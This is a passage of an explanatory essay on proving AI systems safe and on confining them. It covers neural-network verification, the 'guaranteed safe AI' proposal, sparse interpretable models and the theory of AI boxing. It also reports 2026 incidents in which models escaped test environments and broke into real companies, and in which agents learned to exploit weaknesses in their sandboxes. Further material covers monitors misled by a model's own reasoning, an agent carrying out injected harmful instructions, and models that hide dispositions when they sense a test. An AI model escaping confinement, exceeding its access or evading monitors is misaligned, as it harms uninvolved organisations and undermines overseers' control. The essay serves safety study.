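| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one pixel, several or all of them change slightly |

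The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. That is impressive, but the entrants voted on which sets of cases to include and presumably preferred problems their tools could solve.

The vision transformers are the closest in design to a chatbot. Their makers gave them only two or three layers to make verification possible, and the models label only about 60% of images correctly. A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 13 million times as large as either transformer and about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls even a model with a few billion parameters "wildly larger" than anything these tools can usefully verify.

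Verifiers also make mistakes. The tool that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner gave one. Some difficulties come from rounding, since many verifiers treat numbers as exact while computers store approximations. When an output is extremely close to the limit, the answer can depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to write out its proofs so a separate program can check them.

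Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but it then performs somewhat worse. One set of networks in the competition classifies small photographs into ten categories, a task on which ordinary networks get well over 90% right. The network with the best proof results labelled 84% of the photographs correctly. For 66%, the label was correct and the verifier could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 would not alter it. With a limit of 8/255, the corresponding network got 57% right, with proofs for 35%.

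Making the first network wider raised its accuracy to 85% but lowered the share of cases with proofs to 60%. The share of cases in which the verifier ran out of time rose by eight percentage points, more than the six-point fall in proofs. The wider network may therefore resist noise just as well but be harder to verify.

### Writing down what "safe" means

Verifiers often work on resistance to noise, partly because it is easy to define. For a given image x, the network must give the same label to every image x′ in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x by at most ε. Someone can check this without knowing what the image shows, but a network that labels every image "cat" also meets the requirement.

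Safety properties for language are harder to state. One version of the sentence classifier in the table recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. Its designers took such questions, generated many rewordings, and had a language model turn each one into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the rewordings of a question, and used verifiers to check whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover wordings that fall outside every box. It also relies on the much larger model that turned the words into numbers, without checking that model.

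"Does no harm" is harder still, because harm depends on what happens after the system produces its output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on the person and their circumstances. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

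Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of reported injuries. This may work well until a capable system optimises for it, since the system could lower that number by discouraging people from reporting injuries. More capable systems therefore need a more accurate definition of harm.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining three components to deal with these problems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

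In one version of the proposal, a gatekeeper between the AI and the world allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. People then don't have to understand the AI or verify its billions of parameters, as long as they can check what it proposes to do.

Two of the paper's own examples show how much the difficulty varies:

| | Translating a program into another language | A household robot |
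|---|---|---|
| World model | What inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do | Many layouts of homes, and the robot's physical limits |
| Specification | The new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws | The robot does the chores, and no harm comes to people |

Engineers can already express most of the first column mathematically for some simple programs. In the second column, "no harm" still needs a definition, and the world model would have to include the people who live in the house.

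People are too complicated to predict, so under the proposal the world model can allow for a set of possible human behaviours. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. Similarly, a player at noughts and crosses can guarantee a draw without predicting the opponent's moves. The set must include everything people might do, but if it is too broad, the verifier will approve hardly any actions.

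The world model can also be wrong. Suppose the chance of an error is at most ε at each step. If someone has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, it will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand. Proofs therefore give much stronger guarantees over short periods than over long ones.

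### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and that engineers have never obtained one for a machine's behaviour in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

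Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a cautious model need not be exact. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but those mistakes would be safe. Ammann accepts that the check is beyond current science. In a comment on the same post, another co-author describes a more modest machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers might well manage to prove that the machine obeys the list, but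 the biologists on the board would still have to judge, without a proof, whether everything on it is safe.

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the proposal has only moved the problem. Someone now has to show that the world model matches the world, and might do better to study the specific dangers directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that theirs makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit lets other people inspect them, which is an advantage, but does not make them more likely to be true.

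A more practical reply is to plan for errors in the model. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, one advanced and one simple and trustworthy. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the advanced controller will keep the system in a state from which the simple one could recover. If it cannot, the simple controller takes over. A monitor can also switch controllers when events differ from the model's predictions. The design could work well for an electrical grid, but it is much less useful when a single step, such as publishing dangerous instructions, cannot be undone.

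Ammann also concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach fits areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. Both sides therefore agree that nobody can currently prove a general chatbot safe, which largely settles the dispute about feasibility for today's best-known AI systems.

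### What people have built so far

The verification competition includes a miniature version of the proposal. In one set of cases, a neural network controls a small drone, and the world model is another network trained to imitate how the drone moves in two dimensions. The specification is that the drone returns to a stable state from anywhere in a certain region. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, much as a ball loses energy as it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The verifier has to confirm that this quantity falls everywhere in the region.

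A successful proof covers every state in that region, including states nobody tested, but it applies to the imitation of the drone rather than the drone itself. Good average predictions do not guarantee that the proof also holds for the real drone. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

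The British research agency ARIA funds a larger effort called Safeguarded AI. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general models had improved so quickly that its director expected them to acquire the necessary abilities anyway.

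In May 2026, Ammann reported in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million had moved to tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One possible first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems.

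An earlier American programme set a good precedent for proving a firewall secure. It built verified software, including the core of an operating system, that withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter. But a firewall is ordinary software with a fairly clear purpose. Proving it secure would limit what an attacker, human or AI, could break into, but would not show what an AI system is disposed to do.

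### Models built to be readable

Another way to design for safety is to train a network whose workings people can understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with most of their parameters forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept across many units.

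They trained the models on computer code and looked for the smallest part of each that could do a given task. Across 20 simple tasks, these parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same prediction error. One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The complete mechanism for this had nine connections. One unit detected the opening mark, another recorded which kind it was, and a later stage copied that information to the end.

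Understanding another mechanism let the researchers predict a failure, as people hope such understanding will. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. It estimated the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers expected a long list to dilute this average, since two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. When they tried longer lists, the model got them wrong, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

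Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". For a model of a given size, setting more parameters to zero makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger models do better on both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They chose three mechanisms to study closely because they seemed simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's work.

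Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that about 15% of the non-zero parameters in one of these models have an explanation of their own, compared with 0.4% in a small ordinary model.

Researchers disagree about whether readable models must perform worse. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that this trade-off is often a myth. Her best examples are decisions based on a few meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of past convictions, where a short list of rules can match a complicated model. So far, the evidence suggests that readable language models do perform worse, perhaps because predicting text requires far more facts and habits than a short list could hold. But sparsity is only one way to make a model readable, and the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability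 of Large Language Models* (2026) describes four others, including dividing a model into explicit modules and aligning its internal parts with human concepts.

Developers could also use readable models as a step towards proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest extracting the method a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary software and verifying the software. This should work for a simple task such as closing quotation marks. But Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and those are the tasks people use large models for.

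### When AI writes the proofs

During 2026, AI systems proved many theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, often in a form that a computer could check step by step. Writing proofs has always been a large part of the work of verification, so this considerably changes the outlook for verifying some kinds of system.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do it, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or follow its reasoning. Verifying an operating system used to take experts years, and AI could make it routine. AI can also build the verification tools. Vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition and settled only 56 fewer cases than the winner.

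Large networks are less likely to benefit. An AI may find an ingenious proof about a particular network, just as people eventually proved the value of the fifth busy beaver number. But a short proof may not exist, especially if the network's good behaviour depends on millions of unrelated details.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone must also specify what to prove. Mathematicians had already stated the problems that AI solved, but in safety, stating the problem is most of the work. Suppose someone asks an AI for a sorting program, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and its proof is correct, because the customer forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. ARIA's director expects proofs to be much harder to cheat than tests, because they cover every case. That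 is true of the property someone wrote down, but training a system to pass the checker still rewards it just as much as before for exploiting whatever they left out.

AI can help people notice such gaps. It could compare two versions of a specification and produce an example on which they differ, such as the empty list. Ammann's plan for ARIA includes such tools because, as proofs become easier to produce, people's trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. Someone still has to look at the example and decide what they meant.

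The world model is a separate problem, because a proof checker cannot compare it with the world. AI may write better models, but people can find out whether a model is accurate only by observation. Even if proofs become easy to produce, the rule of three still limits what people can conclude from those observations.

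## Can a self-learning system be kept confined?

If people cannot prove that a system will behave well, they can try to keep it from reaching anything it could damage. This looks easier because a barrier is mostly ordinary software and hardware with a clear purpose, which engineers can test and sometimes verify. But a useful system has to send output through the barrier, and that output can do harm. Confinement can make many systems considerably safer, though nobody has shown that it would hold a very capable system through years of use.

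### Programs that leak

Research on confinement began with privacy. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A firm might, for example, give its accounts to a program that calculates tax. The firm wants the tax calculated but doesn't want the program to send the accounts to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

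Forbidding the program to send messages is not enough, because it could store the accounts in a file that its owner reads later. It could also hide information in an output it has to send, such as the bill. If the bill can be any of 1,000 amounts, it can carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information about the accounts. Lampson also described covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads a shared computer, and other users can observe the effect.

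Total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, would prevent such leaks, but Lampson thought it "quite impractical". He proposed instead letting the program call others if each is either trusted or confined too. The customer also decides in advance what may go into the remaining channels, for instance by agreeing on a formula for the bill. Enforcing this may require slowing the program down. A customer who can accept some leakage could instead limit how much information escapes, which would slow the program less.

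Such a limit would protect against some dangers from AI much better than others. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending out a full copy through a channel that carries one bit a second would take about 250,000 years. The same channel could carry about 10,000 characters of text a day, enough for a password or a persuasive letter.

Lampson doubted that anyone would ever find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He also pointed out that a leak usually leaves no trace, whereas a customer who gets a wrong answer at least has the answer as evidence.

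Two of Lampson's assumptions do not suit self-learning systems well. He required a confined program to keep no information from one use to the next. A frozen chatbot without saved notes meets this condition, but a system that keeps learning cannot, because everything it learns is information kept from earlier uses. He also treated the customer as a safe recipient, since his aim was to keep the customer's data from the program's owner. But an AI's answer may mislead the person who reads it. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for a program that gives its customer bad results, short of certifying the program beforehand.

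### From private data to superintelligence

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could confine machines more intelligent than themselves and safely examine their results. Vernor Vinge disagreed in a 1993 essay, quoted in the forum post *satchlj's shortform*. He asked readers to imagine being locked at home with only limited contact with their masters, who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

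Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, who could read perhaps two or three pages in that time. Speed therefore gives the prisoner much more time to prepare each message, but doesn't increase the number of messages the masters can read. Whether the plan works depends on how much the masters are willing to do because of a few pages of excellent advice. If they have decided to do nothing without months of checking, the prisoner's speed helps much less.

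The philosopher David Chalmers was more hopeful at first. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of one of his talks, reports that he expected machines to surpass people through simulated evolution inside a virtual world, which people would create and monitor, and that he thought this was also the safest route. One of his rules was "no red pills", a reference to the red pill in the film *The Matrix* that shows people their world is simulated.

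The following year, in *The Singularity*, Chalmers examined the idea that machines more intelligent than people would design still better machines. By then he thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. His original plan has also become harder to follow, because it called for AI that grows up knowing nothing of the outside world, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including discussions of how to confine AI.

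Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), studied "oracles", which are AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Yampolskiy used Lampson's terms to define the confinement problem for AI as preventing any unauthorised exchange of information through legitimate or covert channels. His proposed protocol aimed only to delay the harm a superintelligence might do, so that people could benefit from the system in the meantime.

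Careful developers will want to test an AI that is as capable as a person before they use it, but the test itself may be dangerous. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how to build a container for such tests that works even if nobody knows the system's abilities or motives. The container would have to stop the system from copying itself to the internet, persuading its operators to do something dangerous, or tampering with the test. If the system tampered with the test, the developers might release it on the basis of false results.

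### Four degrees of confinement

| Degree | What it protects against | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | Any effect through text, files or networks | All practical use | The machine has no link to anything else, and nobody adds one |
| Answers only | Direct action by the system | People have to carry out every step themselves | The channel carries nothing but the answer, and readers judge it well |
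| Limited tools | Damage to anything beyond the tools and files supplied | Any work that needs more than these | The barrier has no flaw the system can use, and people grant access sparingly |
| Monitored network access | Harm that a monitor catches in time | Little, apart from blocked and delayed actions | The monitor recognises harm, and someone acts on its alarms |

People who confine a system until they know how it will behave cannot use the first degree of confinement, because to study the system they have to read something it produces, even if that is only a record of its internal activity. The first degree suits a system that people have already decided not to use.

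Limiting a system to answering questions gives up the least usefulness when people mainly want information. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell advised developers to build this kind of system if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away. But such a system can easily act through its answers. If it writes a program and a reader runs it on an ordinary computer, the system has acted on that computer with a short delay. Lampson's rule would require the reader to confine the program too, but the rule can't be extended to the reader, who remains free to act on what they have read.

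Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives examples of the third degree. The company's ordinary chatbot runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that has no access to the user's files. This limits both the possible damage and what the chatbot can do. Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. By default, that code can reach only a folder the user has chosen, though a misbehaving model could still ruin everything in that folder.

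A third product, Claude Code, works directly on a programmer's computer, and originally asked permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most were presumably harmless, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The company then put a barrier around the agent and let it work inside without asking, and the number of requests fell by 84%. A stricter technical barrier can therefore make human supervision more useful, by saving people's attention for the cases that need it.

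Network access is harder to limit. Operators often approve a list of addresses and block the rest, but Anthropic learned that approving an address also allows everything the system can do there. An outside researcher showed that private files could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which the product must reach to function, even though the barrier was working as intended.

Isolating a model can make it harder for the people in charge to monitor. Business customers asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The isolation that confined the model also kept that software out. Administrators can collect records afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

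### Every useful output is a channel

Suppose a hospital asks a confined system which of two approved drugs to give a patient, and the doctors have decided beforehand that they would be willing to give either. The worst the system can do through its answer is to pick the less suitable drug. Let A be the set of permitted answers and u(a) how well things turn out if people act on answer a. The outcome people can count on is

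v = min over a in A of u(a)

and the best they can hope for is the maximum over the same set. Adding another answer to A can raise the maximum, but it can never raise the minimum. This is the main trade-off in confinement.

People can examine both outcomes of one yes-or-no question in advance. Twenty such questions allow about a million (2^20) sets of answers, and a page of free text allows far more than anyone could examine. The formula also assumes that no covert channel is open and that people keep to their plan after reading the answer.

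The trade-off is mildest for answers that a simple program can check, such as mathematical proofs. People would need to see only which theorems had passed the check, so they would get most of the benefit without reading any persuasive prose. A plan for reviving a company is at the other extreme, because people may be able to check it only by carrying it out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a partial remedy: put each question to several slightly different oracles and show people the answer only if all of them agree. This would catch errors that the systems make independently but not errors they share, and systems trained on similar data by similar methods probably share many.

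Alfonseca and colleagues cite Bostrom's argument that even limiting a system to minimal communication cannot fully guarantee safety. Strictly speaking, that is true, but letting a system send a single bit is very different from giving it an internet connection, and most practical choices lie between the two.

### The test environments of 2026

Several companies' models got out of their test environments in 2026, mostly because someone had set the environments up wrongly. Developers test how well a model can break into computers by giving it a practice network and asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of information. They usually switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the model's full ability.

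Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told the models they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the tests. Models then broke into the systems of real organisations. Including one that Anthropic found later, there were four such incidents, over seven test runs. The earliest took place in January, and neither company knew of the open connection until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything either.

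Meta and Google then confirmed similar events. In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular said Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that it was a "sandbox escape". According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Google's model got into three companies' systems during a test in May. Google's Heather Adkins said the model stopped each time it realised that the company was real. Irregular attributed these events to the same issue and said it had fixed all known problems.

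These announcements largely stem from one fault at one contractor, so they should not count as independent evidence. They still show how far a single mistake can spread when competing companies use the same supplier.

The incidents also show that people can believe a system is confined when it is not. Anthropic lists ordinary precautions that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs while they ran. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it believed none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is probably right, since the models used an open connection and did not have to break through any isolation. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether well-built isolation would hold.

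Chalmers had hoped to keep an AI from discovering that its world was simulated. In these tests, the damage came from models that had been told they were in a simulation and tended to explain away signs that the systems they had reached were real. The false statement gave them a reason to be less careful when there was no barrier. Anthropic first blamed mainly the set-up, but later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

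OpenAI's test environment, by contrast, was isolated, and its models broke out of it. In July they exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27, more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month before the alarm, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

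This is better evidence against confinement, because OpenAI deliberately built a barrier and it failed. But the barrier relied on complicated software connected to other systems. A computer with no network connection would not have failed in this way, though it would have been much less convenient for running large tests. The monitoring did raise an alarm, but people misjudged what it meant.

In the case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing, Mythos 5 acted against uninvolved people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of confinement. It is evidence about how the model behaves when it is free to act, and so about why someone might want to confine it.

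### The people and programs that read the output

Vinge's prisoner gets out by giving advice, so much of the theoretical literature is about persuasion. The evidence that an AI could persuade people to release it is limited. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky ran informal role-plays in which he played a confined AI and tried to convince another person to let it out. He convinced some of them, but he kept the conversations private, so it is hard to judge how he did it or whether he would have succeeded if the stakes had been real.

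The 2026 incidents are a more concrete example, although the reader was a program. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to hide anything. A reader can therefore be misled by accepting a system's account of its situation, even when the system is not trying to deceive.

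Another kind of monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests. But Anthropic tested it against incidents it already knew about, and future failures may be different.

People can also bring harmful instructions in from outside. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving an agent harmful instructions that looked routine. When Anthropic repeated the instructions 25 times, the agent carried them out 24 times. The company says a human contractor would have done the same. It concluded that only limits on which files and addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the harm, because they work regardless of what the agent or the employee has been persuaded to do. This favours technical barriers over people's judgement, provided the barriers are set up correctly.

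### When the system improves and the barrier does not

A barrier that held one model may not hold the next. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Every extra feature of the virtual machine, even a display, gives the agent more software in which to look for flaws. Containment has become harder because models have got better at finding flaws that may have been there for years.

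Training can also teach a system to test its own barrier. According to Axios, OpenAI found in its investigation that agents in one training run came to look for and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings whenever their proper tools were missing or broken. Some then received rewards for finishing the task. Cursor's coding model picked up its bad habits in much the same way, but this habit weakens confinement. A program written by hand has no such tendency unless someone puts it there. Confining a system while it learns is therefore harder than confining a finished one, because developers must ensure that they never reward an attempt to get round the barrier.

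People also lower barriers as systems become more useful. Anthropic reports that by 2026 it routinely gave its model enough access to bring down one of the company's internal services, because its developers got more done that way. A year earlier, it would have refused outright. The company says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as models gain abilities and access.

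Barriers can improve too. Engineers can use AI systems to find flaws and fix them before anyone runs a dangerous test, and they can replace the most exposed parts with verified software. They also have an advantage over an attacker, because they can remove features from the barrier and leave less to attack. Anthropic's experience suggests checking custom-built components first. The widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, and the component that failed was one the company had built itself.

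Defenders are more likely to keep up if they connect the system to fewer things. A system that only sends proofs to a checker needs a small barrier, whose code engineers could examine line by line. An agent that browses the web, runs code and reads email needs a large barrier that changes every time someone adds a tool.

### What an imperfect barrier is worth

Laboratories have long confined dangerous viruses and bacteria to study them, and the work has produced vaccines and treatments. The barriers sometimes fail. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, and investigators thought leaking drains were the most likely route. People repaired and inspected such sites and continued the research. The comparison supports confining AI for study, but a capable agent, unlike a virus, might look for flaws in its confinement.

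A barrier can lower the risk a great deal even if it sometimes fails. Suppose a system tries something harmful in 10% of tests, the barrier fails in 5% of those cases, and nobody stops the system in time in 20% of the cases where it gets through. The chance of harm in one test is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Without the barrier the risk would be 2%, so a barrier that fails one time in twenty cuts it by a factor of twenty. Haider likewise recommends accepting imperfect barriers if their error rate is small.

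The calculation works only if each figure takes the earlier failures into account. If the barrier and the people fail for the same reason, the last figure may be close to 100% instead of 20%. Anthropic's tests had a related weakness. The company was running the models without their usual safeguards, which was safe only if the environment was sealed. It turned out not to be, so the models were able to take actions that those safeguards would have blocked.

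Small failure rates also add up over many runs. In its first review, Anthropic found that models had broken into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. A developer who ran a hundred such tests would very probably have seen no break-ins.

People can still switch today's systems off, which limits the harm when a barrier fails. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet, and it reports that none of the models had copied itself elsewhere. But six months had passed since the first incident, which put Anthropic in the position of Wiener's operator, who has a working switch but doesn't know when to press it. Some of Bostrom's proposed measures would make switching off quicker, such as the tripwire, which shuts a system down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Switching a system off would still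 be of little use if it had already put copies on computers its makers do not control.

Confinement is therefore most useful when it is brief and the system needs few connections, as in a well-prepared test lasting a few days. Confinement until people know the system's processes could last far longer. If a barrier has a 2% chance of failing each year, it has an 82% chance of holding for ten years (0.98^10) but only a 55% chance of holding for thirty. These figures assume the risk stays the same every year, which is optimistic if the system behind the barrier keeps learning.

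## What would have to be known before a confined system is let out?

If a barrier has a small chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at some point grows the longer people rely on it. Anyone who confines a system "until it is understood" should therefore decide beforehand what would count as understanding it. Otherwise the confinement could continue indefinitely, or end only because somebody loses patience.

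### Four possible stopping rules

| Let the system out when people have | Who could judge this | Can they get there? |
|---|---|---|
| A complete account of how it works inside | Interpretability researchers with full access to the model | Not soon, for large models |
| An account of its dangerous behaviours only | The same researchers, checked by a team that plants flaws for them to find | For some known behaviours |
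| A proof that it has certain stated properties | A proof checker for the proof, and experts in the area for the choice of properties | For small networks and narrow uses |
| Statistical evidence from tests, with monitoring afterwards | Outside testers and regulators | Already, where a single failure does limited damage |

People judging an account of how a system works would have trouble knowing when it was complete. Barez and colleagues point out that turning a network's computations into an explanation people can follow always loses information, and nobody knows how much. Several explanations may also fit the same behaviour. People could ask an AI to judge, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI, so it would need auditing too. This rules out a guarantee for every case, though a simpler supervisor could still catch many problems.

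Complete understanding may also be the wrong standard. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are false but true enough for the purpose. For example, engineers design wings as if air were a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules. On this view, people understand a system well enough when their simplifications are good enough for the decision they face, so letting a system run a power station requires better simplifications than letting one recommend films.

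Explaining only the dangerous behaviours is more realistic, but researchers first need a list of them. Before 2025, hardly anyone would have listed hostility caused by training on insecure code. Barez and colleagues add that detectors based on a model's internal activity can get much worse on unfamiliar inputs, and a released system is sure to encounter such inputs. Capable models might also learn to compute in ways the detectors miss.

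A proof is the easiest of the four to judge, but experts would still have to agree that it proves the right property, and nobody knows how to state that property for a general chatbot.

Relying on statistical evidence means giving up on knowing the system's processes. It also makes release a permission that people can withdraw if they find a problem while monitoring the system, instead of a single decision. Barez and colleagues favour a similar approach. They think developers should generally be free to release systems that meet rigorous practical thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses. Waiting for complete understanding would delay benefits and cut off the feedback from real use that safety research needs.

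The rule should probably depend on the worst harm a single failure could cause. Tests are enough for a translation system, but people would need a proof or a very good explanation before releasing a system that could cause a catastrophe. At present they mostly have neither.

### What a confined system cannot show

Some behaviour depends on surroundings that confinement removes. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor office tower, run by software that learns from the traffic. If floor 34 hosts a week-long conference, the software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, then unlearn this afterwards. The manufacturer cannot find out in the factory what the lifts will do that week. The software also learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of how it works, and more testing would not have removed them.

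Developers can reproduce some outside conditions in tests while a system is still confined. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes running a new model in contexts taken from real use, to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often they will occur. These contexts should give a much more realistic mix of requests than questions chosen to be difficult.

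Past use cannot show what people will ask for once they discover that the new model can do more, or what they will do with its answers. Suppose a model gives the same investment advice to a million people. If they all follow it on the same morning, prices will move and the advice may turn out to be bad. Nobody would learn this from a confined copy, because each conversation may look sensible on its own.

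Good behaviour in confinement is also weak evidence if the system can tell that it is confined. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system has a harmful disposition which it would hide whenever it knew it was confined, and a 50% chance that such a system would know. However many tests it passes, the chance that it has the disposition cannot fall below

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

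More tests of the same kind can rule out only the possibility that the system has the disposition and cannot distinguish a test from real use. To get below 5.3%, people need another kind of evidence. They could examine the system's internal activity or make the tests harder to distinguish from real use. Simulated deployment helps with the latter because it uses contexts from real use, which contain few of the usual signs of a test.

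Strict confinement makes it harder to learn how a system would behave once released, because having no network, few tools and the same few questioners gives it many clues that it is being tested. So the safest conditions for studying a system may also be the least informative. A junk-mail filter doesn't pose this problem, because it cannot recognise a test and has no aims to conceal.

### Approved in March, updated in April

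Suppose a regulator approves a customer-service model in March, and in April the developer trains it further on a month of conversations. All the regulator's evidence is about the March model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks "loss of certification" above computing time as the main drawback of continual learning in use. Test scores, attack exercises and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. The paper presents a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file. That may well help with record-keeping, but people want an approval because of what it implies about behaviour, and learning changes behaviour even when the file stays the same.

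The change need not be deliberate. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour if malicious users feed it bad data or it accidentally unlearns its safety training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a fragile model whose safety scores fell after further training on harmless data. It argues that testing a model's outputs before an update cannot guarantee how the model will behave afterwards.

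The regulator can at least find out how much has changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, suggests a simple measure of drift between version t and the next:

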